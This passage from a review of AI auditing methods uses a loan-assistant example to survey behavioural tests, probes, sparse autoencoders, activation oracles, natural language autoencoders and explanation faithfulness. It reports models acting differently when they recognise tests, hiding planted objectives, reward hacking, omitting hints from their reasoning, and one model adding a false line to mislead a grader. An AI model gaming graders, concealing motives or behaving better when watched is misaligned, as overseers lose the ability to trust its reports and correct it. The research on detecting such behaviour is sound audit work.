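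It is harder to say how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts audits. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report that misaligned behaviour became more common when researchers reduced this awareness, so ordinary tests make these models' behaviour look better than it is. But in other models, researchers in 2026 linked lower awareness with less concerning behaviour. One possible reason is that a model may treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and play the villain. Because the measured failure rate may be too low or too high, an auditor can't correct it simply by adding a safety margin.

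### Making tests more like real use

One remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. Petri's auditor originally had to invent everything the target saw, including the software project a coding agent was meant to work on. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme instead gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, Anthropic reports that the share of realism comparisons the audits won rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

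The experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations for that result. Awareness of the test may not have been holding back reward hacking in the first place, or the tests may still have been too easy to spot, since they lost about two out of three comparisons.

Dish, an add-on to Petri, extends this approach. Anthropic says Dish can run tests with the model's real system prompt and the real software that surrounds the model in use. This makes the test closer to the deployed system and harder for the model to recognize as a test. An outside auditor would need the provider to share the prompt and software, or at least to run the test on the auditor's behalf.

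An audit can also start from a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes the opening of a session between a programmer and a coding agent and has an auditor model continue it, to test whether the agent is overeager, meaning that it does more than the user asked for. Across three recent coding models, the continuations kept most of the realism of the original sessions, and each model was overeager in its own way. The method is practical for outsiders because it doesn't require a provider's private traffic.

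The work covered only three models, and the auditor had a restricted set of actions and could behave differently from one run to the next. Everything after the real opening is a simulation, so a model that responds to the first half of a session as genuine may respond to the second as a possible test. The lender would have to take realistic openings from conversations with actual applicants, who gave their financial details to get a loan and may not want an auditor to read them.

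## Reading a model's internal state

Behavioural tests are least useful for the lender's third claim, that the assistant has no concealed objective. A model that steers applicants towards more expensive loans only in rare circumstances can pass thousands of trials. An auditor with white-box access can also examine what the model computes as it produces an answer.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in some of the research below, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 150 million numbers, and a reader can't interpret any of them on its own.

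### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to read activations is a *linear probe*, which tests for one concept chosen in advance. The auditor collects texts with and without the concept and records the activation h at some layer for each. A common recipe then subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

For a new text, the auditor multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in w and adds up the results. A high total means that the activation resembles the first group. This takes almost no compute, so a provider could run a probe on every token of its traffic.

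A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list confusing correlation with cause among the field's known pitfalls and recommend following a probe with an intervention. For example, a probe may be able to tell which of the lender's applicants have irregular incomes simply because the model has just read their applications. If changing the activations along w changes the loan decision, the auditor has evidence that the income pattern affected the decision.

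A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, and training pushes most of the strengths f to zero for any given token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and guess at a label for it, such as "criticism of regulation". Lan and colleagues also warn that a direction can fail to activate on some examples of the concept it seems to represent, so an inactive "hidden fees" direction is weak evidence that the model isn't representing hidden fees.

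### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The auditor inserts the activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and adds a question, such as "Does the model expect this customer to repay?"

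Activation oracles give readable answers, but those answers are hard to trust. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. They also describe text inversion, a problem in which an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. The auditor then learns nothing beyond what the text itself would have shown.

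Oracles also give no indication of how confident they are. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, using models trained to hide a secret word. When the auditor could list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one worked best. That would suit an auditor who wants to know which of three loan products a model favours, but not one who has no idea what might be wrong.

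### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs neither a chosen concept nor a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The *activation verbaliser* (AV) takes a single activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* (AR) sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

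L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a description sampled from AV(h)

E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text, and train both models on the summaries it writes. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions and penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point, so that the text stays readable.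 The reconstructor is trained on the verbaliser's descriptions at the same time.

The researchers measure success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

In this formula, h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training on summaries typically reaches 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions lose between a fifth and two fifths of the variance. The score also weights all variance equally, so it would barely fall if a description omitted a small signal that matters a great deal for safety.

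The two models could also develop a private code that carries information in word choice or order rather than in meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The unexpected Russian replies

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of its internal state referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka", a possible cue for Russian, with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions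 repeatedly referred to the language the model would eventually use and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

This pattern suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English while the responses stayed in the original language.

The training data independently confirms the result, so this is one of the better demonstrations of the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method was necessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the odd behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for their five best hypotheses. Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Somebody would still have had to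 pick the right guess from the list, and the descriptions may have helped with that.

### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text. The verbaliser's description for a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Its description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim repeated across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading descriptions for their themes and seeking independent confirmation.

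An auditor who has the conversation can catch a false statement about it, but has no comparable way to check a claim about the model's internal state, such as "the model is concealing the fee". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the difficulty to the training objective. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too. If the verbaliser wrote "the customer is angry" whenever the model was about to recommend the costlier loan, the reconstructor could learn the pairing and rebuild the activation well. The initial training on summaries makes this extreme case unlikely, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

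Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a partial answer. In the carrot couplet, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The word "rabbit" in the description therefore corresponded to something the model used. An auditor would have to repeat the experiment for each important claim.

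Researchers have since reduced the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, worked with Qwen3-8B and made the checkable claims substantially more accurate by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the same supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making the descriptions worse at identifying a book's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer, so a higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more useful tool. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training objective. Their verbaliser learns to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its text,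 which curbed the growth of invented claims in three families of models.

The other limitation is the amount of computation required. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and they can miss the ones that matter.

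### Unspoken awareness of a test

The best-known use of these autoencoders is to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Opus 4.6's responses to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 tokens at random from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of its 50 descriptions.

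By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's visible text contained no mention of being tested. Anthropic's summary gives figures for two of them: 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure was below 1% on ordinary conversations from claude.ai.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Pushing the activations towards a "this is a test" direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations in that experiment, although several differences were within the noise.

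These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate in themselves. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another. With 50 descriptions per response, it would flag about 40% of responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) even if the model never recognised a test. Reading more tokens would raise that figure. The measure can also be too low. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the 50 tokens tended to miss the relevant passage. Anthropic's statement that Claude "is aware" on 26% of the SWE-bench problems is therefore stronger than the method supports.

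The 5% threshold is also rough. The researchers based it on 50 ordinary coding sessions. The grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. That is a rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from normal use.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, later trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a known answer to test against. They tried to predict it from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation points towards.

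Each method's score is how often it ranks a response with the symbol above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method had a median score of 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the lens and 0.63 for oracles. On one set, none of these did clearly better than guessing.

The symbol is an imperfect label because it mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The model printed it on 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test but on only 5% of prompts from a set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues' result casts doubt on the methods they tested as detectors of unspoken awareness, though they used only one model. They didn't test natural language autoencoders, so it remains unknown whether those would do better.

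### The case for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need internal access because black-box tests cover only a fraction of possible inputs and can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of its filter. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers it covers without fixing the bias.

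An auditor who has a model's weights can compute gradients and fine-tune the model, as well as read its activations. *Gradients* measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input, and the auditor can use them to search for inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed. For providers who fear theft, Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the auditor runs any analysis on the model through a controlled interface but can't copy the weights.

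The argument shows that some tests are impossible without internal access, but not that auditors with this access will find more problems. Researchers have since measured directly whether they do.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, two of which learned it from documents describing it and two from example conversations. Within each pair, one model received stronger training against confessing than the other.

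An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. The agent could always chat with the model as usual, and the researchers added one tool at a time, with 16 runs per model for each tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
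| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of a reply in the target's mouth, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations already collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three leading tools are all black-box, and without the helper model they did no better than chat alone. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

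Part of the trouble was that the agent made poor use of the tools, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. On one model that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder produced labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The gap also affected black-box tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did.

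The tools also clearly helped in some cases. Chat alone identified a model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, and adding an activation oracle raised it to 14. But text completion with a helper model identified the hostility in 15.

AuditBench shows that internal access isn't automatically better than well-designed questioning. Internal access may still be useful, since a more capable investigator might make better use of the same output, and the benchmark didn't include natural language autoencoders. The winning tool, text completion, suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. Its gains largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. It also requires giving the model raw text without the usual chat formatting, which many commercial interfaces don't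 allow, so an outside auditor of the lender's assistant might need the provider's help to use even this black-box tool.

### When a model doesn't explain itself

A black-box audit works well when the model states its bias in its output. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily test models stated their planted bias and how often a black-box audit found it. Comparing black-box audits with internal tools on models that readily state their biases will therefore underrate the internal tools.

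Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information, much as a lender might. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

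When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients tracking the fields that drive the decision, while most of the other tools mainly detect which fields the model has read. The models had only two billion weights and the rules were simple, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a commercial assistant. Missing or false explanations are the relevant case for the lender's third claim, because a model with a concealed objective can't be relied on to describe it.

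### An audit for a hidden objective

The most favourable result for internal access comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic deliberately misaligned. Anthropic trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

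Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent look for the root cause of such oddities. With a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the choice to known reward-model biases. Earlier successes on this task had depended on access to the training data.

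The autoencoder could reveal a motive that the model had learned to hide, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though some conditions were favourable. The researchers placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant signal, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to choose. An autoencoder trained at a later layer yielded no mention of reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the older rules undervalued it. When the agent could search only the texts from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the fake paper, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When the agent could search the data from every stage, it tended to look in the wrong part, and the autoencoder did raise its success rate.

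Anthropic has also reported hidden reasoning in models without a planted objective. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway and added a line stating "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. Anyone who reads the code can see the false line, but the claim about its motive rests on the descriptions, which can't be checked against a known answer.

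### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Most of these experiments use behaviours that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues tested three internal tools on behaviours that arose naturally. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output range of a short program in 26 of 30 responses because two variables were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

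The researchers collected over a thousand such edits for this model, only some of which changed its behaviour. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of each edit, either from the conversation alone or with a tool for reading the model's internal state. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

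Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to detect because they leave something out of place, such as a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. A natural cause is usually part of the prompt and doesn't stand out. The results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers took models trained to hide a secret word and subtracted the original model's activations from theirs. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tried. If the lender's provider had fine-tuned an open model, an auditor could make the same comparison with the public original.

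The negative result is limited because Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviours whose cause can be found by changing the prompt, which an auditor can do without internal access. They still consider the failure a bad sign for harder cases, such as deciding whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested influenced its answer.

How much a tool adds also depends on how well another model could do the task without it. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, given the essay, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input. For some questions, an auditor may learn more by having a stronger model read the transcript than by inspecting a weaker model's internals.

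### Evidence from the wrong case

Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) examined 600 audit reports written by a language model. Each report interpreted one of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, under one of ten arrangements of evidence. The model wrote some reports from notes about the passage alone, and others with internal evidence of how a second model had processed the passage, including labels from a sparse autoencoder. In a control condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from a different passage.

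The auditing model cited an average of 10.13 items per report when it had the right internal evidence and 9.65 when it had evidence from the wrong case. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5, and 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The model could still read the passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then attached irrelevant citations. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

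Even with the right internal evidence alone, reports were no better than those based on notes about the passage. They scored about the same for correctness (4.60 against 4.68) but lower for tying claims to the text (3.25 against 4.52). Reports based on both kinds of evidence were rated the most useful, though they also had the most material to draw on.

The reports came from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the internal evidence from an even smaller one, Gemma 2 2B. A stronger auditing model might have noticed the mismatch, and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would. The task was to interpret a policy passage that contained the answer. In a search for a concealed objective, the internal evidence may be all a reviewer has. Irrelevant evidence could then do more harm, because the reviewer would have no passage to check the conclusion against.

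An auditing firm can run Yoo's control on its own work by giving the same auditor internal evidence from another case without telling them. If the auditor's findings and stated confidence stay the same, they did not depend on the internal evidence cited in the report.

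## Explaining a single output

The lender has refused the applicant who asked for €5,000. Even if the error rate across thousands of decisions is low, this refusal could be an error. The applicant wants to know the reason for it, partly to catch any wrong figure in the credit file and partly to know what to change before applying again.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose the assistant's decisions follow a points rule that the applicant can't see. A missed payment adds 3 points of risk, and a string of recent credit applications adds 2.5. A short credit history and high card balances add 4 points together, but neither adds any alone. These figures come from an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Suppose also that the lender refuses anyone with more than 6 points. The applicant has all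 four problems and scores 9.5.

A *feature attribution* divides the score among the inputs. One common method, the Shapley value, starts from a reference applicant with none of these problems and adds the problems one at a time, in every possible order. Each factor's share is the average amount it adds. The missed payment always adds 3. The short history adds 4 if the high balances were added first and 0 if they weren't, so its share is 2, as is the share of the high balances. The four shares add up to 9.5.

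A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. If x is the real application, the task is to find:

x* = the x′ closest to x that the system approves

Somebody has to decide what "closest" means. In this example, a longer credit history or lower card balances would each be enough, but the applicant can pay down a card within months, while a credit history lengthens only with time.

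| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if only this changes | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 | Refused (6.5) |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | Refused (7) |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | Approved (5.5) |
| High card balances | 2 | 4 | Approved (5.5) |

A language model can also explain its output in words. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Here it might read, "The missed payment and the recent credit applications make this loan too risky." This explanation matches the two largest shares in the table, but it omits the change that would have secured the loan, which was paying down the cards. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and avoiding new credit applications would bring the score down only to 7.

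### Two conditions for faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split this into two conditions. *Agreement* means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes, for example by changing an input. If the explanation implies that a change will move the score by Δ̂, and the score actually moves by Δ, then agreement requires:

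|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. *Validity* means that the model's training prepared it for the kind of change being made.

The Shapley shares fail on agreement if the applicant reads them as forecasts of how the score would change. The share for high card balances is 2, but lowering the balances takes 4 points off the score. The shares divide the total correctly but mislead anyone who uses them to decide what to fix.

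An explanation can predict an experiment's result perfectly and still not be valid. Suppose an auditor blanks out the credit history field and the score rises by 5 every time. An explanation that gives credit history a weight of 5 matches this result. But if every application in the training data had that field filled in, the model never learned what a blank means, and the rise may only reflect how it reacts to an incomplete form. That is little evidence of how the model treats a real person with a short credit history.

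### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common mathematical form to find out why. Some criteria test whether attribution values track changes in the model's score. Others test whether the score drops sharply when the factors named in an explanation are removed, and others whether it stays high when only those factors are kept.

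The points rule is enough to produce a conflict. Suppose the lender can name two reasons and is choosing between these pairs:

| Reasons named | Drop when both are removed | Score when only these two remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payment, high card balances | 7 | 3 |

The second pair scores better under a criterion based on removing the named factors, and the first scores better under one based on keeping them, though neither measurement is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a bare list of reasons is ambiguous, because it could mean that the refusal depended on these factors or that these factors were enough to cause it. The auditor has to decide which claim matters for the purpose at hand before measuring anything. If the lender advertises its explanations as "95% faithful", nobody can verify that claim until the lender names the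 criterion.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in refusal letters. It ranks factors by their Shapley shares, measured against an approved reference applicant. In the bank's illustration, the reference is at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cut-off, because the letter should tell people where they fell short of qualifying.

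Factors that act together are harder to handle. When only two reasons are allowed, the Shapley ranking leaves out the card balances, so an applicant whose balance on file is a clerical error has no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases, and an applicant may need more than one kind of explanation.

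### Why auditors should also check unreported factors

Checking an explanation takes repeated runs, so an auditor with a limited budget might check only the factors the explanation calls important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) that this rewards leaving factors out.

In one set-up, a model answers a question and then reports, for each factor, the probability p that changing the factor would flip the answer. To check a report, an auditor replaces the factor three times, measures the fraction of flips D, and subtracts (p − D)² from the model's score. Suppose a factor flips the answer half the time. Three trials can't produce a fraction of exactly one half, so even an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average when checked. If the chance of a check is proportional to the reported number, a false report of 0 is never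 checked and loses nothing.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent that maximizes only its score. Under proportional checking, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and the rest as zero. Adding a bonus for each reported factor made the agent exaggerate factors that had no influence. When the auditor instead spread 10% of the same budget evenly over all factors, regardless of the report, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

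Ten per cent won't always be enough. The theorem compares honesty only with reporting nothing, and the share it requires depends on how strongly the factors influence the answer. If every factor flipped the answer half the time, the formula would require more than 25% with three trials per factor, or about 9% with ten.

Real models don't yet play this game well. Five commercial models switched almost completely between suppression and honesty when researchers showed them the expected payoffs, but adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. A lender with lawyers can work out the payoffs without being shown them. If a regulator tests only the reasons given in refusal letters, the lender has the same motive to leave out an awkward reason, so some checks should cover factors that no letter mentions.

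### Written reasoning as evidence

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% (cited in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026).

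Those figures depend heavily on which model judges the transcripts. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models, could not reproduce the DeepSeek result. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, the rate was close to the published one, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts considerably more faithful, and there is no answer key to show which judge was right. The replication also found that every model tested still followed some hints, which contradicts statements in Anthropic's system cards that newer Claude models hardly use them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, although the judge could see only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

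An applicant who sees only a model's final answer, and not its reasoning, also misses most of the evidence of what influenced it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 final answers. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and some models might have picked the same wrong answer without the hint. These problems don't easily explain such a large gap between reasoning and answer.

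The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard to do without it. A model can silently follow a hint that states the answer, but if finding the hinted answer takes a long calculation, it generally needs to write the steps down. Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested this on eleven models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). Models followed simple hints without mentioning them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints too, but almost always mentioned them.

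Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether models ignored the complex hints because they failed to decode them or because working through them made the models more reluctant to follow them. Difficulty also varies by model. Most of the eleven models needed written steps to multiply long numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely did. Nobody had given the models a reason to hide anything, and many wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have followed it silently. That habit might disappear if developers penalised models for what their reasoning reveals.

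For the loan applicant, the argument addresses the wrong risk. A model may need written steps to work out a complicated scheme for steering customers towards costly loans, but it needs hardly any computation to mark someone down for an irregular income or a foreign-sounding name. Such a judgement therefore resembles the simple hints that models often leave out of their written reasoning.

Barez and colleagues therefore accept written reasoning as a way to communicate and to monitor models, but not as a sufficient explanation. They would require that the answer depend on the stated steps, that the steps include every critical cause, and that the logic be sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an incomplete explanation when asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying digits, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had also used something like a memorised table of approximate sums.

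The lender seems to have good grounds to investigate if the assistant's reasoning mentions the applicant's nationality, but learns little if it doesn't. An auditor can learn more by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. If no edit changes the decision, the model probably based it directly on the application.

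Outsiders often can't run that test because current Claude, GPT and Gemini models show them only summaries of the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that developers shared raw reasoning with METR, under agreed terms, in a pilot risk assessment. It also warns that future models may reason in internal numbers and leave no text to read.

### Models built to be interpretable

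Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs think a model's output is hard to explain because developers train the model only to predict well, then look for an explanation that its training did nothing to make possible. Their own model, Steerling-8B, has explanations built into its structure.

Just before the output, the model has to pass its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts. The score ℓ for each possible next token y is then an exact sum:

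ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ_c is the contribution of one concept c, and ρ is whatever the concepts don't cover. Removing a concept's contribution from this sum changes the score by exactly φ_c, so agreement holds by construction. To support validity, training repeatedly hides some of the input tokens and has the model fill them in. An auditor can then hide a token to measure its effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Researchers fit sparse autoencoders only after training, by contrast, so the model doesn't have to compute with the concepts the autoencoders find.

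The developers had to build the concept list themselves, using software that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. The extra layer takes up 4% of the model's weights. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. These are the developers' own results. A model with eight billion weights is also far less capable than the commercial assistant a lender would rent.

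The labels in an exact sum can still be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. In a loan decision, "financial stability" could likewise carry information about nationality, and the sum would still be exact. The layers that compute the concepts are also as opaque as those in any other model.

Lenders have long made credit decisions with scorecards that add up points for each factor. If the factors don't interact, a factor's Shapley share equals the effect of changing it alone, and the conflict in the points rule disappears. The lender could let the assistant talk to customers and leave the decision to a scorecard. It would then know the reason for every refusal, though it might lose some accuracy.

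### What the law requires

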